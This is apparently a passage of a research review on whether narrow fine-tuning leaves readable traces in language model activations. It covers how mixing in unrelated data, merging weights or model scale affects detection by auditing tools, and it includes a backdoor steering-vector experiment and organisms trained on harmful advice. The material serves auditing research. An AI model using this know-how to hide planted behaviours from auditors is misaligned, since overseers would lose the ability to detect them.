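Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting, because a constant bias toward the subject lowers the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token) on every training document. The model could instead learn to recognise texts about cakes and apply the bias only to them, but a constant bias is simpler and works just as well on these documents.

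Overfitting usually means a model predicts its training examples better than new examples of the same kind. The cake bias should help on new cake documents too, and it does harm only on text about other topics.

To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues removed the bias and checked which predictions got worse. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text. At the middle layer, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along the average difference δ̄ with the corresponding part of the original's activation:

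h̃ = P · h(original) + (I − P) · h(fine-tuned), where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

P keeps the part of a vector that lies along δ̄, and I − P keeps the rest. The replacement therefore changes only one of a thousand or more directions. The upper layers then compute their predictions from h̃. The causal effect of the bias is the loss with the replacement minus the loss without it. If the overfitting account is right, this effect should be positive on the fine-tuning documents, where the bias helps, and negative on unrelated text, where it hurts.

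The first prediction held in all three models when the results were averaged over three false facts. The second held in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B but not in Gemma 3 1B.

The Gemma result is hard to interpret because fine-tuning seems to have moved this model so far from the original that replacing activations along almost any direction does damage. To measure this general damage, the team used 64 comparison directions, each the difference between the original model's activations at two random positions in chat data. Directions drawn at random would have been too easy a comparison, since the upper layers may hardly use them. Replacing activations along the comparison directions generally had little effect, but it did more damage in Gemma, about as much on unrelated text as removing the bias did. Gemma therefore neither supports nor contradicts the claim that the bias hurts on unrelated text.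 On the fine-tuning documents, removing Gemma's bias still did much more damage than replacing activations along the comparison directions.

### Diluting the documents with web text

If a constant bias helps only because the training data contain no text on which it hurts, adding unrelated text should weaken it. Minder and colleagues trained the same three small models on the 40,000 synthetic documents plus up to 80,000 samples from C4, a large collection of web pages. The results are averages over three false facts according to the paper's text, and a footnote lists them as the cake tips, the Kansas vote and the ALS drug, but the chart's caption gives the number as five. Three is probably right, since the team used the same three in several other tests.

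| Documents to web texts | Web texts added | Share of web text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0.1 | 4,000 | 9% | Large drop in the trace, to baseline in Llama |
| 1:1 | 40,000 | 50% | No agent averages above 2 |
| 1:2 | 80,000 | 67% | Steering close to baseline in all three models |

The trace fell steadily in Qwen and Gemma as the team added more web text, though some relevant tokens remained in Qwen even at a ratio of 1:2. In Llama, most of the drop came with the first 4,000 web texts.

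At a ratio of 1:1, the agents' average grade of 2 or lower still allows for some successful runs, because a 2 means that the agent found the broad subject. But in an earlier, smaller trial, where the team trained the Kansas organism on 16,000 documents, the ADL agent's grade fell from 3 without mixing to 1, the lowest possible, at 1:1.

Mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama, whose False Fact Alignment score fell along with its trace. A model that has learned less about cakes should have a weaker cake trace anyway, just as it does after training on fewer documents, so this may explain some of the drop in Llama's trace. In Qwen and Gemma, the trace fell a lot while the score fell only a little, so those two models are better evidence that mixing weakens the trace itself.

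A rough calculation helps to explain how so little web text could have such a large effect. Let b be the strength of the bias. Suppose it changes the loss on each fine-tuning document by −g·b + ½k·b², so that some bias helps and too much hurts. On each unrelated text it adds ½m·b², since the original model already predicts such text about as well as it can. With r unrelated texts for every document, the total loss is lowest at

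b = g / (k + r·m)

Mixing in unrelated data leaves 1 / (1 + r·m/k) of the bias that training on the documents alone produces. If m equals k, a 1:0.1 ratio leaves 91% of the bias and a 1:2 ratio leaves 33%. If m is ten times k, the same ratios leave 50% and 5%. An early, steep drop would therefore make sense if a cake bias raises the loss on ordinary text much more than a slightly wrong amount of bias raises it on cake documents.

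### What remains at 1:2

The team also repeated the causal test on the 1:2 models. Removing the average difference still raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents, but only by roughly half as much as in the unmixed models. The mixed models had trained for three times as many steps, which should have moved them further from the original and made any replacement more disruptive. This result is therefore more likely to understate how much the trace weakened than to exaggerate it.

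At a ratio of 1:2, steering can barely detect the trace, yet half of its causal effect remains. In the calculation above, the causal effect on a fine-tuning document is g·b − ½k·b², so halving it leaves about 29% of the bias. This requires m to be about 1.2 times k, in which case a ratio of 1:0.1 should remove only 11% of the bias. The readouts fell by much more than that. The formula is too crude to be conclusive, but the mismatch suggests that the trace may become hard to read long before it disappears. This could happen because training on C4 probably adds its own constant shift to the average difference, and ADL reads only the direction of the combined vector.

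In the mixed models, the replacement made predictions on unrelated text slightly worse. Minder and colleagues say the average difference now partly reflects what the models learned from the web text, so removing it also removes something useful. General damage from the replacement could also explain the result, as it could in Gemma. The comparison directions come from the unmixed models, so they don't show how much damage a replacement along any direction would do after three times as much training.

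Some bias may even be the right solution for a mixed model at the start of a text. One or two tokens are often too few to predict whether a cake document or a web page will follow. If half of the model's training texts were about cakes, giving cakes a substantial probability there lowers its average loss. Further into a web page, the same bias would make its predictions worse. ADL reads only the first five tokens, where this bias should be most persistent. Measuring the mixed models at later positions would show whether they had learned to drop the bias once the subject was clear.

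### Changing the data works better than blocking the direction

Minder and colleagues also tried to prevent the bias without changing the training data, using a technique called concept ablation fine-tuning. They took the average differences at the first five positions, then fine-tuned the models again while removing everything along those five directions from the middle layer's activations. This weakened the trace only modestly, and the agents' grades changed in the intended way in just one of the three models.

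We would expect this failure if the overfitting account is right. The documents were still all about one subject, so a constant bias still lowered the loss. Blocking five directions leaves many others in which training can build the same bias. When unrelated text is mixed in, a constant bias in any direction raises the loss on that text.

Mixing was less effective on the harmful-advice organisms. The team retrained models on bad financial, medical and sports advice, with and without unrelated conversations from the UltraChat dataset. The models trained with those conversations had a weaker trace, but an agent with the ADL material still scored higher than the best comparison agent with fifty questions.

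The type of unrelated data may be part of the reason. The false-fact organisms were trained on unrelated web pages, and ADL also measures the trace on web pages. The harmful-advice organisms were trained on unrelated conversations, which penalise a finance bias in conversations but perhaps less at the start of a web page. A fair test would train each kind of organism with each kind of unrelated text.

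The harmful behaviour survived mixing as well. For some subjects, a judge rated a slightly smaller share of coherent answers as badly misaligned after mixing, but that share depended far more on the subject than on mixing. Financial advice produced the most misalignment and medical advice the least. The models trained on mixed data also wrote about as coherently as those trained on unmixed data. This is encouraging for someone building a model organism, because training can weaken the trace without removing the behaviour the organism is supposed to have.

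### Mixed organisms that are no harder to read

Szablewski and colleagues found no such dependable effect. They built organisms on OLMo2 1B, a small model whose whole training process is public, with three quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They trained each quirk in three ways, using synthetic documents, example conversations, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For each version, they also trained a counterpart on data that included one unrelated sample for every sample about the quirk.

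Of these nine pairs, the team left out the submarine organisms trained on documents because their ordinary answers revealed the quirk. In the other eight, an activation oracle and an investigator tried to identify the quirk from activations on unrelated prompts. Mixing in unrelated data made them substantially less successful in two pairs, substantially more successful in two, and hardly changed their success in four.

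The main difference between the two experiments is that Minder and colleagues used the same 40,000 documents at every ratio and let the amount learned vary, while Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the versions of a model trained on the same quirk showed it about equally often. If mixing makes a quirk harder to learn, the mixed version needs more training to catch up, and that training could restore some of the trace. This would explain Llama's result better than Qwen's and Gemma's, since those two models lost much of their trace with little loss of learning.

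The two groups also used different readouts. An activation oracle is a trained model and may be able to use a weak signal that a list of 20 words would miss. Szablewski and colleagues also tried Logit Lens on the activation differences, which is closer to ADL. Many of those scores were no better than noise, but the usable ones moderately favored the mixed organisms being less readable, so the two studies disagree less when they measure similar things. Their steering results were too sparse to support a conclusion.

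Mixing may have looked less effective than it is in the OLMo study for two reasons. The cake organisms were already hard to read, which left less room for a drop. Szablewski and colleagues also found, after their experiments, many duplicates in HelpSteer3, the chat dataset they had mixed with the example conversations and the DPO data. The unrelated data were therefore less varied than the 1:1 ratio suggests.

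The random order of the training data is a less likely explanation. The team retrained the cake organisms with two other orderings, and the scores varied much less between orderings than between training methods. They lacked the resources to repeat this for the quirks that were easier to read.

Mixing had equally uneven effects on organisms that learned a quirk by imitating another organism's answers. It lowered the oracle's success by an average of 17.4 percentage points when the imitated organism had learned from example conversations, but raised it by 9.8 points when that organism had learned from documents. With DPO, the average changes were less than 2 points.

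A more realistic form of dilution had a more consistent effect. OLMo's developers published the data for its DPO stage, so Szablewski and colleagues could repeat that stage with the quirk planted in part of the data, instead of training on the quirk separately. The resulting organisms had the lowest or second-lowest oracle and steering scores in essentially every comparison. The oracle succeeded on them 10.8% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for trained organisms overall. We can't attribute the whole gap to the unrelated data, because the training method also changed and DPO can itself make organisms less readable.

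### The cost of mixing in chat data

Unrelated data can also damage a model organism. Wang and colleagues examined 19 of the OLMo organisms and found that those trained on a mixture of example conversations and chat data had lost some of their general chat ability, and that their written reasoning had become easier to tell apart from the original model's. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against adding chat data arbitrarily, while Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended behaviour.

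These recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Minder and colleagues mostly judged their organisms by the trace and the planted behaviour, while Wang and colleagues also wanted them to remain as capable and natural as the original model. A chat model's developer has already trained it carefully, and further training on conversations from another source can undo some of that work. Mixing in such data therefore reduces the trace but may also make the model less capable or natural.

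Wang and colleagues prefer to merge the finished organism with the original model by averaging their parameters:

W(merged) = (1 − q) · W(original) + q · W(fine-tuned)

Here q is between 0 and 1, and a smaller q keeps the organism closer to the original. For small changes to the parameters, merging should shrink the activation difference to about q times its former length but leave its direction nearly unchanged. ADL rescales the difference before decoding it, so the decoded words might be almost the same as before merging. Unlike merging, mixing changes what the model learns.

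Their clinical organisms can't be used to decide between the two approaches, because even the unmixed, unmerged versions had almost no readable trace. Testing either approach requires organisms with a strong trace, such as the ones trained on cake documents.

### What happens with much broader fine-tuning

Chat-tuning uses data far more varied than any of these mixtures. If that variety prevents a readable bias, it would explain why the chat models that Minder and colleagues examined lack a clear trace.

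Chat-tuning is also difficult to test. The developers' training data weren't available, so the team used another chat dataset instead and gave the judge a generic description of chat-tuning. It is also hard to say which words a chat-tuning trace should contain. The seven Chinese phrases that the judge counted as relevant in Qwen mean things like "on this basis" and "under the condition". In Llama 3.2 1B, the judge accepted "#", "import" and "def" from the chat model's ordinary activations, and the team dismissed them as false positives. Chat-tuning could leave a constant offset as large as the cake model's but one that doesn't decode into words about any subject.

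The three image-and-text models, all built on Qwen2.5 VL 3B, are a better intermediate case because each has a subject. ADL found hardly any relevant words in them and only a slight effect from steering. This is consistent with the trace fading gradually as the training data become more varied.

Another possible cause is that the models trained on images with text, while ADL measured the trace on text alone and so might have missed a bias tied to the presence of an image. When the team asked the models to "Tell me about this image" without supplying one, the original model usually refused, but the fine-tuned models often described something from their training subject, which revealed more about the fine-tuning than the activations on web text did.

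### An earlier reference model doesn't dilute the trace

Broad training can also enter the comparison if the investigator has only an older copy of the model. Minder and colleagues tested this on five false facts in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, using the raw model as the reference. The difference then included all of the chat-tuning, but the subject of the fine-tuning was still readable.

The arithmetic shows why this is so different from mixing. For the same text, layer and position,

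h(final) − h(raw) = [h(chat) − h(raw)] + [h(final) − h(chat)]

The second bracket is the same difference that ADL analyzes in the usual comparison. Using the older reference adds the effects of chat-tuning without removing any of the effects of narrow fine-tuning, so any loss of readability comes from the added vector.

Mixing in unrelated data changes what the model learns from the narrow data. When a model trains only on cake documents, the first batch pushes it toward a constant bias. In a mixed batch, the unrelated texts counteract that push from the start, so the bias never becomes as useful. Whether broad training took place alongside the narrow training therefore matters more than how much of it the model has had.

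An auditor may therefore be able to find recent narrow fine-tuning by using an older raw model as the reference. The experiment doesn't cover broad training after the narrow data. Such training could penalise the bias and gradually remove it, and developers who add specialised data early often train on a lot of other data afterwards. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks to be harder to detect the earlier they enter training, although they tested only the DPO stage and separate training after it.

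### Does dilution work differently in larger models?

The closest evidence on size comes from research on forgetting, in which a model gets worse at general text as it learns something specific. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, used five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text, with between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, and made up to 5% of the training mixture pretraining data. After 1,500 runs, they found that this formula predicted the loss on pretraining text well:

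loss after = loss before + A · D^β / ((1 + B·p) · N)^α + E

D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters and p is the share of pretraining data. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. Forgetting increases with the amount of fine-tuning data and decreases with model size.

Because p and N appear in the same bracket, adding pretraining data reduces forgetting in the same way as using a larger model. For scientific papers from arXiv, B is 544, so mixing in 1% pretraining data has the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters by 6.4. The table shows how much of the middle term remains after each change, calculated from the fitted constants.

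| Fine-tuning text | Remaining with 1% pretraining data | Remaining in a model 31 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 25% | 8% |
| Mathematics problems | 4% | 8% |
| English Wikipedia | 49% | 16% |

The sizes in the study span a factor of 31. Bethune and colleagues found mixing most useful for text that differs a lot from the pretraining data, such as the mathematics problems. Mixing helped less with Wikipedia, which is closer to ordinary web text.

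In this formula, mixing in a given share of pretraining data reduces the middle term by the same fraction at every model size. Small models gain more in absolute terms only because they forget more without mixing. If the trace behaved the same way, mixing would weaken it by the same proportion at 1.7B and 32B parameters.

Some evidence connects the trace to forgetting. In Qwen and Llama, removing the trace improved predictions of unrelated text, so the trace caused some of the forgetting in those models. But forgetting includes many other changes, and Bethune and colleagues measured only loss. Qwen3 32B is also 25 times larger than their largest model, and even their specialised datasets are much more varied than 40,000 documents about the same few baking tips.

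The two studies' ranges of unrelated data also don't overlap. Bethune and colleagues stopped at 5%, while Minder and colleagues' smallest addition was a ratio of 1:0.1, or about 9% of the samples. Since 1% already reduced forgetting a great deal, the trace is worth testing at ratios below 1:0.1. In the models where 1:0.1 already causes a large drop, much of that drop may happen at smaller ratios.

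The proportion of the trace that mixing removes could also vary with model size. Bethune and colleagues suggest that small models must divide their capacity between old and new tasks, while larger ones can learn something new and keep most of what they had. Once unrelated text is mixed in, a larger model might therefore learn to represent cakes only when they are relevant. Mixing would then remove more of its trace, with less loss of learned facts.

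The three small models can't test this, because differences between model families could easily hide an effect of size. Llama 3.2 1B lost far more of its false facts than Gemma 3 1B did at about the same size. Mixing still affected the behaviour of the 70B organisms in *Believe It or Not*, although they learned their false facts anyway, but this gives little evidence about how much of the activation trace mixing removes.

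An experiment on this question would have to measure the trace's strength as well as its readability. Suppose the trace has strength 1 in a small model and 0.5 in a large one, and ADL reveals the subject only if the strength is at least 0.3. If mixing in unrelated data halves both strengths, the trace is still readable in the small model, at 0.5, but not in the large one, at 0.25. Someone looking only at the word lists would conclude that mixing weakens the trace more in large models, even though it halved the trace in both.

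One could avoid this by training a mixed and an unmixed organism at each size on the same documents and computing

remaining strength = δ̄(mixed) · δ̄(unmixed) / ‖δ̄(unmixed)‖²

A value of 1 would mean that the trace kept its full strength along its original direction after mixing, and 0 would mean that nothing remained along that direction. The measure needs no decoder or judge. Computing it for Qwen3 at 1.7B, 8B and 32B would cover the range of sizes within one family, and using a few mixing ratios between 1:0.01 and 1:1 would show whether the curve has the same shape at each size.

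## Is there a theoretical reason for traces to shrink with size?

There are theoretical reasons to expect fine-tuning to change a large model's activations less than a small one's, but none clearly implies that the subject of the fine-tuning becomes harder to read from the activations. The best-developed argument concerns width, the number of values in an activation. It depends on an assumption that may not hold for fine-tuning, and the theory of LoRA suggests that activations change more in wider models when the learning rate stays the same.

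### How a wide network learns with tiny changes

A wide network can change its output a lot while each of its internal values hardly moves. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has a single hidden layer of n neurons and the output

f = Σ v(i) · x(i)

where x(i) is the activation of neuron i and v(i) is its output weight. Under the neural tangent scaling, each output weight has a size of about 1/√n. A neuron's gradient is proportional to its output weight, so a training step changes each x(i) by only about 1/√n. But all these changes push the output the same way. The output adds up n products of 1/√n and 1/√n, so it changes by about 1 at any width. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) describes the same effect in deep networks, where contributions that are insignificant for each neuron add up to a substantial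 change.

Researchers call this lazy training. The values x(i) are about 1 in size, so the length of the activation grows as √n while the length of the change stays about the same. The relative change therefore falls as 1/√n.

Yang and Hu propose a different scaling, the maximal-update parametrisation, which makes the output weights smaller and lets the internal values change more. In the simple network, each output weight is about 1/n and each x(i) changes by about 1. The output still changes by about 1, but the relative change in the activation no longer depends on width. They prove that, for the networks they study, every scaling that is stable and allows learning falls into one of these two regimes as width goes to infinity.

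Activations have 2,048 values in Qwen3 1.7B and 5,120 in Qwen3 32B. In the lazy regime, the relative change in the larger model would be √(2,048 / 5,120), or about 0.63, times that in the smaller one. If the relative variation between texts stayed the same, averaging over 25,000 web texts instead of 10,000 would compensate for the smaller change.

Even that correction may be unnecessary. The scatter is the part of fine-tuning's effect that varies from text to text, so lazy training would shrink it, relative to the whole activation, by the same factor as the trace and any constant shift. The signal-to-noise ratio would stay the same, and ADL rescales the average difference before decoding it. In the lazy limit, then, a wider model's difference vector should be smaller relative to its activations but decode into much the same list of words.

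### Is fine-tuning lazy?

Language models can't stay in the lazy limit throughout training. Yang and Hu show that in this limit, a pretrained network is no better a starting point for fine-tuning than a randomly initialised one. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends this result to adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which developers commonly use for language models. Pretraining does help fine-tuning, so real models must learn features during pretraining. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) suggests that ordinary networks escape the lazy limit because their width is finite and their training steps are larger than the theory allows.

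Fine-tuning could still be lazy after a pretraining phase that wasn't. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, an early language model that is far smaller than any of the model organisms. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, with 16 or 64 examples per label. Training counted as lazy if it passed three tests:

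- A predictor built only from the original model's gradients did at least 90% as well as fine-tuning.
- A linear approximation accounted for at least half of the improvement.
- The gradients themselves changed little.

Eight tasks passed consistently.

When training is lazy, a single formula describes how learning from one text affects the model's output on another:

change in f(web page) ≈ −η · χ · K(web page, cake document)

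Here η is the learning rate, χ is the rate at which the loss changes with the output, and K is the dot product of the gradients for the two texts. Training on a cake document therefore changes the output on a web page to the extent that the two texts have similar gradients. In Yang and Hu's simple network, K settles at a fixed value as the width grows. A very wide lazy network's outputs could be as biased toward cakes as a narrower one's, even though its activations had moved less relative to their size.

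But it is doubtful that false-fact training is lazy. Malladi and colleagues' theory predicts lazy fine-tuning in wide models when the pretrained model already handles the task well, and increasingly well as it gets wider. Much of a cake document is ordinary prose, which meets this condition fairly well. The false tips don't, because a model with more knowledge of baking should assign a lower probability to the claim that cakes bake at 450°F. The organisms are also trained on 40,000 documents instead of a few dozen examples.

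The learning rate matters as well. On a news classification task, the gradient-based predictor did well, but fine-tuning with Adam still wasn't lazy. Malladi and colleagues think a very small learning rate would have been enough for the task, but the best results came from a larger rate, which led to more complex training.

More recent papers disagree on how common lazy fine-tuning is. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites experiments that support the linear approximation for pretrained language models. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the approximation doesn't always hold in ordinary fine-tuning, and makes training lazy by adding a penalty that keeps the parameters close to their original values.

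If the linear approximation holds for the cake organisms, halving the weight changes in a trained organism should halve its activation difference without changing its direction. Testing this on both Qwen3 models would show whether the larger one is closer to the lazy regime.

### Why LoRA needn't become lazier with width

With LoRA, a layer with original weight matrix W and input z gives

output = Wz + α · B · A · z

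where α is a fixed multiplier and A and B are the two thin matrices that LoRA trains. A turns the n values of z into r intermediate values, where r is the rank, and B turns these back into n values.

*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) works out how much this addition changes during training. It simplifies Adam to an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient, so every trainable number moves by exactly η at each step. The changes in the simple lazy network were small because the gradients were small, and using only the sign removes that cause.

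Suppose A starts with random values and B with zeros. The change in each output value per step is then of the order of whichever is larger:

η·α·r or η²·α·r·n

The first term comes from updating B alone, since each output value adds up r contributions of size η. The second comes from updating both matrices. Each intermediate value adds up n changes of size η, all in the same direction, so this term grows with the width. If B starts random and A starts at zero, both terms grow with the width.

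The table applies these results to the two Qwen3 widths, assuming that both models use the same rank, multiplier and learning rate.

| Theory | Dependence of the relative change on width n | Change at 5,120 compared with 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy limit | 1/√n | 0.63 |
| Maximal update | None | 1 |
| LoRA, A random at the start | Between none and n | 1 to 2.5 |
| LoRA, B random at the start | n | 2.5 |

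Developers often lower the learning rate for larger models, which offsets this growth. Chen and colleagues recommend a rate that falls as 1/√n for the first LoRA setup and as 1/n for the second. Both rates keep the change in activations constant as the width grows. *Stable-LoRA* (2026) has the same goal and defines training as stable when the output change neither grows nor shrinks with width.

A LoRA trace could still shrink if someone lowered the learning rate further than that. For the change to fall to 0.63 in the first setup, the learning rate for the 32B model would need to be about 63% of the rate for the 1.7B model if the first term dominates, or about 50% if the second does. Any comparison of traces across sizes should therefore report the learning rates, because a modest difference in learning rate could produce the same reduction that is predicted from width.

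These predictions are rough. Chen and colleagues' theory covers one trainable layer and one training example per step, and their experiments mainly test the effect of rank, not width. Qwen3 32B also has more layers than the 1.7B model, and an analysis of width doesn't account for how the changes accumulate from layer to layer.

Comparing the weight changes is another way to check for an effect of width, and it doesn't require running any text through the models. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) shows that for square matrices, maximal-update scaling amounts to keeping the spectral norm of the weight change constant as the width n grows. In the lazy limit, this norm would fall as 1/√n. Comparing the spectral norm of α·B·A at the two sizes would show which prediction is closer, although a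 large weight change might act mostly on directions unrelated to the trace.

### A smaller update for the same behaviour

A larger model might also need less adjustment to learn the same thing. The classic evidence comes from Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Instead of training all of a model's parameters, they trained a short list of numbers z and used a random projection P to spread it over the whole model:

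θ = θ(original) + P · z

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest length of z at which the model does nearly as well as with full fine-tuning. With a z of 200 numbers, a RoBERTa model reached 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance on a test of recognising paraphrases. After the same number of pretraining updates, larger models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions.

However, intrinsic dimension counts the directions in which the parameters have to move, not how far they move. Fine-tuning could still move them a long way along a single direction. ADL might even work better in that case, since a change that uses few directions is less likely to be scattered across unrelated ones.

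*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) restricted the update in another way, by freezing the model's weights and using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train only steering vectors. For nearly all combinations of model and dataset, this gave improvements similar to full fine-tuning. In a few cases it did better, including with Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B. The results provide little evidence about size, but they show that a small update can consist entirely of added vectors, which is the kind of change that ADL looks for.

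The efficiency argument is stronger if it concerns distance rather than the number of directions. If a larger model's predictions respond more to each unit of bias toward cakes, it would need less bias to predict the cake documents equally well. But it would also learn the bias faster, so whether it ends up with less bias depends on how long training lasts.

A small extension of the earlier calculation of the best bias shows both effects. Let a be the model's responsiveness, so that a bias b changes the loss on cake documents by −a·g·b + ½a²·k·b². If training follows the gradient from zero, the bias after time t is

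b = g / (a·k) · (1 − e^(−a²·k·t))

The table compares a model of responsiveness 1 with one of responsiveness 2, with g and k both set to 1. The effect on predictions is a·b, and its best possible value is 1.

| Training time | Bias, a = 1 | Bias, a = 2 | Effect on predictions, a = 1 | Effect on predictions, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
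| 5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Early in training, the more responsive model has the larger bias. By the end, its bias is half as large as the other model's, but the effect on its predictions is never weaker. With a fixed set of documents, a larger model may therefore learn their shared subject more fully than a small one that hasn't finished learning it. Patchscope and steering also run the difference through the model's own upper layers, so the same vector would have a larger effect on a more responsive model's output.

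Nobody seems to have measured how this responsiveness changes with size. One could do so by adding a cake vector of the same relative length to the original 1.7B and 32B models and comparing how much their predictions of cake documents improve.

### Does forgetting ease with scale?

Minder and colleagues suggest that the traces are related to forgetting. If larger models forget less, they might also become less biased toward the new subject. Bethune and colleagues' formula supports the premise that larger models forget less, for models of up to 1.27 billion parameters.

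*An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) found the opposite. After training on a series of instruction tasks, larger models' scores fell further on tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and the largest BLOOMZ model, with 7.1 billion parameters, had the biggest drop. But the larger models also started with higher scores, and all sizes finished at about the same level. A score that starts just above chance has little room to fall, so part of the trend may come from how forgetting was measured.

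The two studies also measured different things. Bethune and colleagues measured how well models predicted pretraining text, while the BLOOMZ study measured test scores. A model can lose the habit of answering a test in the right format without getting much worse at predicting ordinary text. A trace is more likely to affect the prediction of ordinary text than test scores, so Bethune and colleagues' result is more relevant, but their models were much smaller than Qwen3 32B.

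Kalajdzievski (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* that forgetting grows with the number of parameters fine-tuned and the number of training steps. At a given LoRA rank, a square matrix in Qwen3 32B has 2.5 times as many trainable parameters as one in the 1.7B model. This doesn't necessarily mean the larger model forgets more, because it also has many more frozen parameters.

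Kalajdzievski also found that the better a LoRA model did on its new task, the more it forgot, in a nearly linear relationship. If traces follow the same pattern, how well a model has learned the false facts may explain the strength of its trace better than the model's size does.

Other results don't show a simple trend with size. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites an earlier study in which forgetting depended on architecture and pretraining quality, with some models degrading sharply and others barely changing. It also cites Kotha and colleagues, who concluded that fine-tuning skews how a model infers its task but doesn't erase its abilities.

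A constant bias toward cakes fits that last description well, because it makes baking a likely topic for every text. A larger model might correct the wrong guess sooner, once the text makes its subject clear. It would then show little forgetting on long texts but could still have a strong trace at the first five tokens, where ADL measures it. Less forgetting in larger models is therefore weak evidence that their traces are fainter.

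### When LoRA learns a single vector

The theory so far concerns how much the activations change, but for ADL it matters just as much whether the change is the same on every text. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that LoRA can learn something close to a constant steering vector in Gemma 3 12B, a model between Minder and colleagues' 9B and 32B organisms in size.

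Researchers studied cases in which a model draws conclusions that its training data never state. For example, a model that has learned to pick the safe option in many scenarios can describe itself as cautious. They trained a LoRA adapter on a single layer and recorded the vector it added to the activations at 40 token positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors was almost always close to 1 or −1, so the adapter was adding vectors along nearly the same line in both texts.

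Wang, Engels and colleagues also averaged these vectors and added the average to the original model in place of LoRA. On a task about identifying a hidden function, the averaged vector reproduced some of the learned behaviour, though less reliably than LoRA. For the model trained to be safe, Logit Lens decoded the averaged vector into words such as "lowering" and "cautious" in several languages, along with "clarinet". The vectors for the other tasks didn't decode into meaningful words.

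The result doesn't guarantee the kind of trace that ADL finds. A similarity of −1 means two vectors point in opposite directions, and vectors that flip direction from text to text would largely cancel in an average. ADL also reads only the first five tokens, while the team used the last 20 tokens of each passage because the vectors at very early positions sometimes spiked in size.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) applies the same analysis to models fine-tuned on insecure code and on a word game. It builds one kind of steering vector from the LoRA activations and trains another directly.

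A model can behave conditionally without a conditional change in its activations. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a steering vector for a backdoor, a behaviour that should appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. They added the same vector to the last token of every prompt, and the model still behaved differently with and without the trigger on new examples of the kind used in training. The later layers seem to have made the vector's effect depend on the trigger. Larger models might learn to represent cakes only when they are relevant, which would weaken the trace, but they could also keep a constant cake vector and use it only in texts about baking.

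However, the direction of a learned vector can depend on chance. In one experiment, steering vectors trained for the same function with different random seeds had low cosine similarity to one another. Comparing only one model organism at each size could therefore be misleading, because one training run may happen to produce a more readable direction than another.

### Chance matches become weaker in wider models

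Greater width should make traces easier to read in one way. Two random directions in n dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√n, which is 0.022 at a width of 2,048 and 0.014 at 5,120. In a wider model, the parts of the activation difference unrelated to cakes will therefore have less chance overlap with the direction for any given word.

A word list is a harder test, because it picks out the best matches from the whole vocabulary. Among V random directions, the largest similarity to a given vector is roughly

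√(2 · ln V / n)

For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the highest cosine similarity expected by chance is about 0.11 at a width of 2,048 and 0.07 at 5,120. A relevant word has to exceed this value to reach the top of the list, so a weaker match is enough in the wider model.

The bar falls by a factor of 0.63, the same factor by which the trace would shrink in the lazy limit. In a pessimistic case, the trace would shrink this much while the irrelevant parts of the difference kept their relative size. Even then, the accidental matches would weaken in proportion, and the relevant words would stand out as much as before.

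This calculation assumes random activations, but real activations tend to vary along far fewer directions than their width allows. If the number of directions in use grows more slowly than the width, chance matches will weaken less than the calculation suggests. Greater width also does not help with irrelevant words that do not appear by chance, such as words about formatting that come from a general change in style.

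Larger models may also represent the subject of the fine-tuning documents more precisely. Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that a steering vector works by activating a concept that the original model already has, and *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* makes a similar assumption. A larger model probably has more such concepts. If one of them closely matched the documents, such as a concept for dubious kitchen advice, fine-tuning could shift the activations directly along that concept's direction, and the trace might reveal more about the documents than "Culinary".

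But a richer set of concepts could also split the trace among oven temperatures, frozen butter and vanilla extract, making it weaker along each. The list of words would then be more varied and might contain more of the false details, even if no single word came close to the probability of about one half that "Culinary" had in the 1B model.
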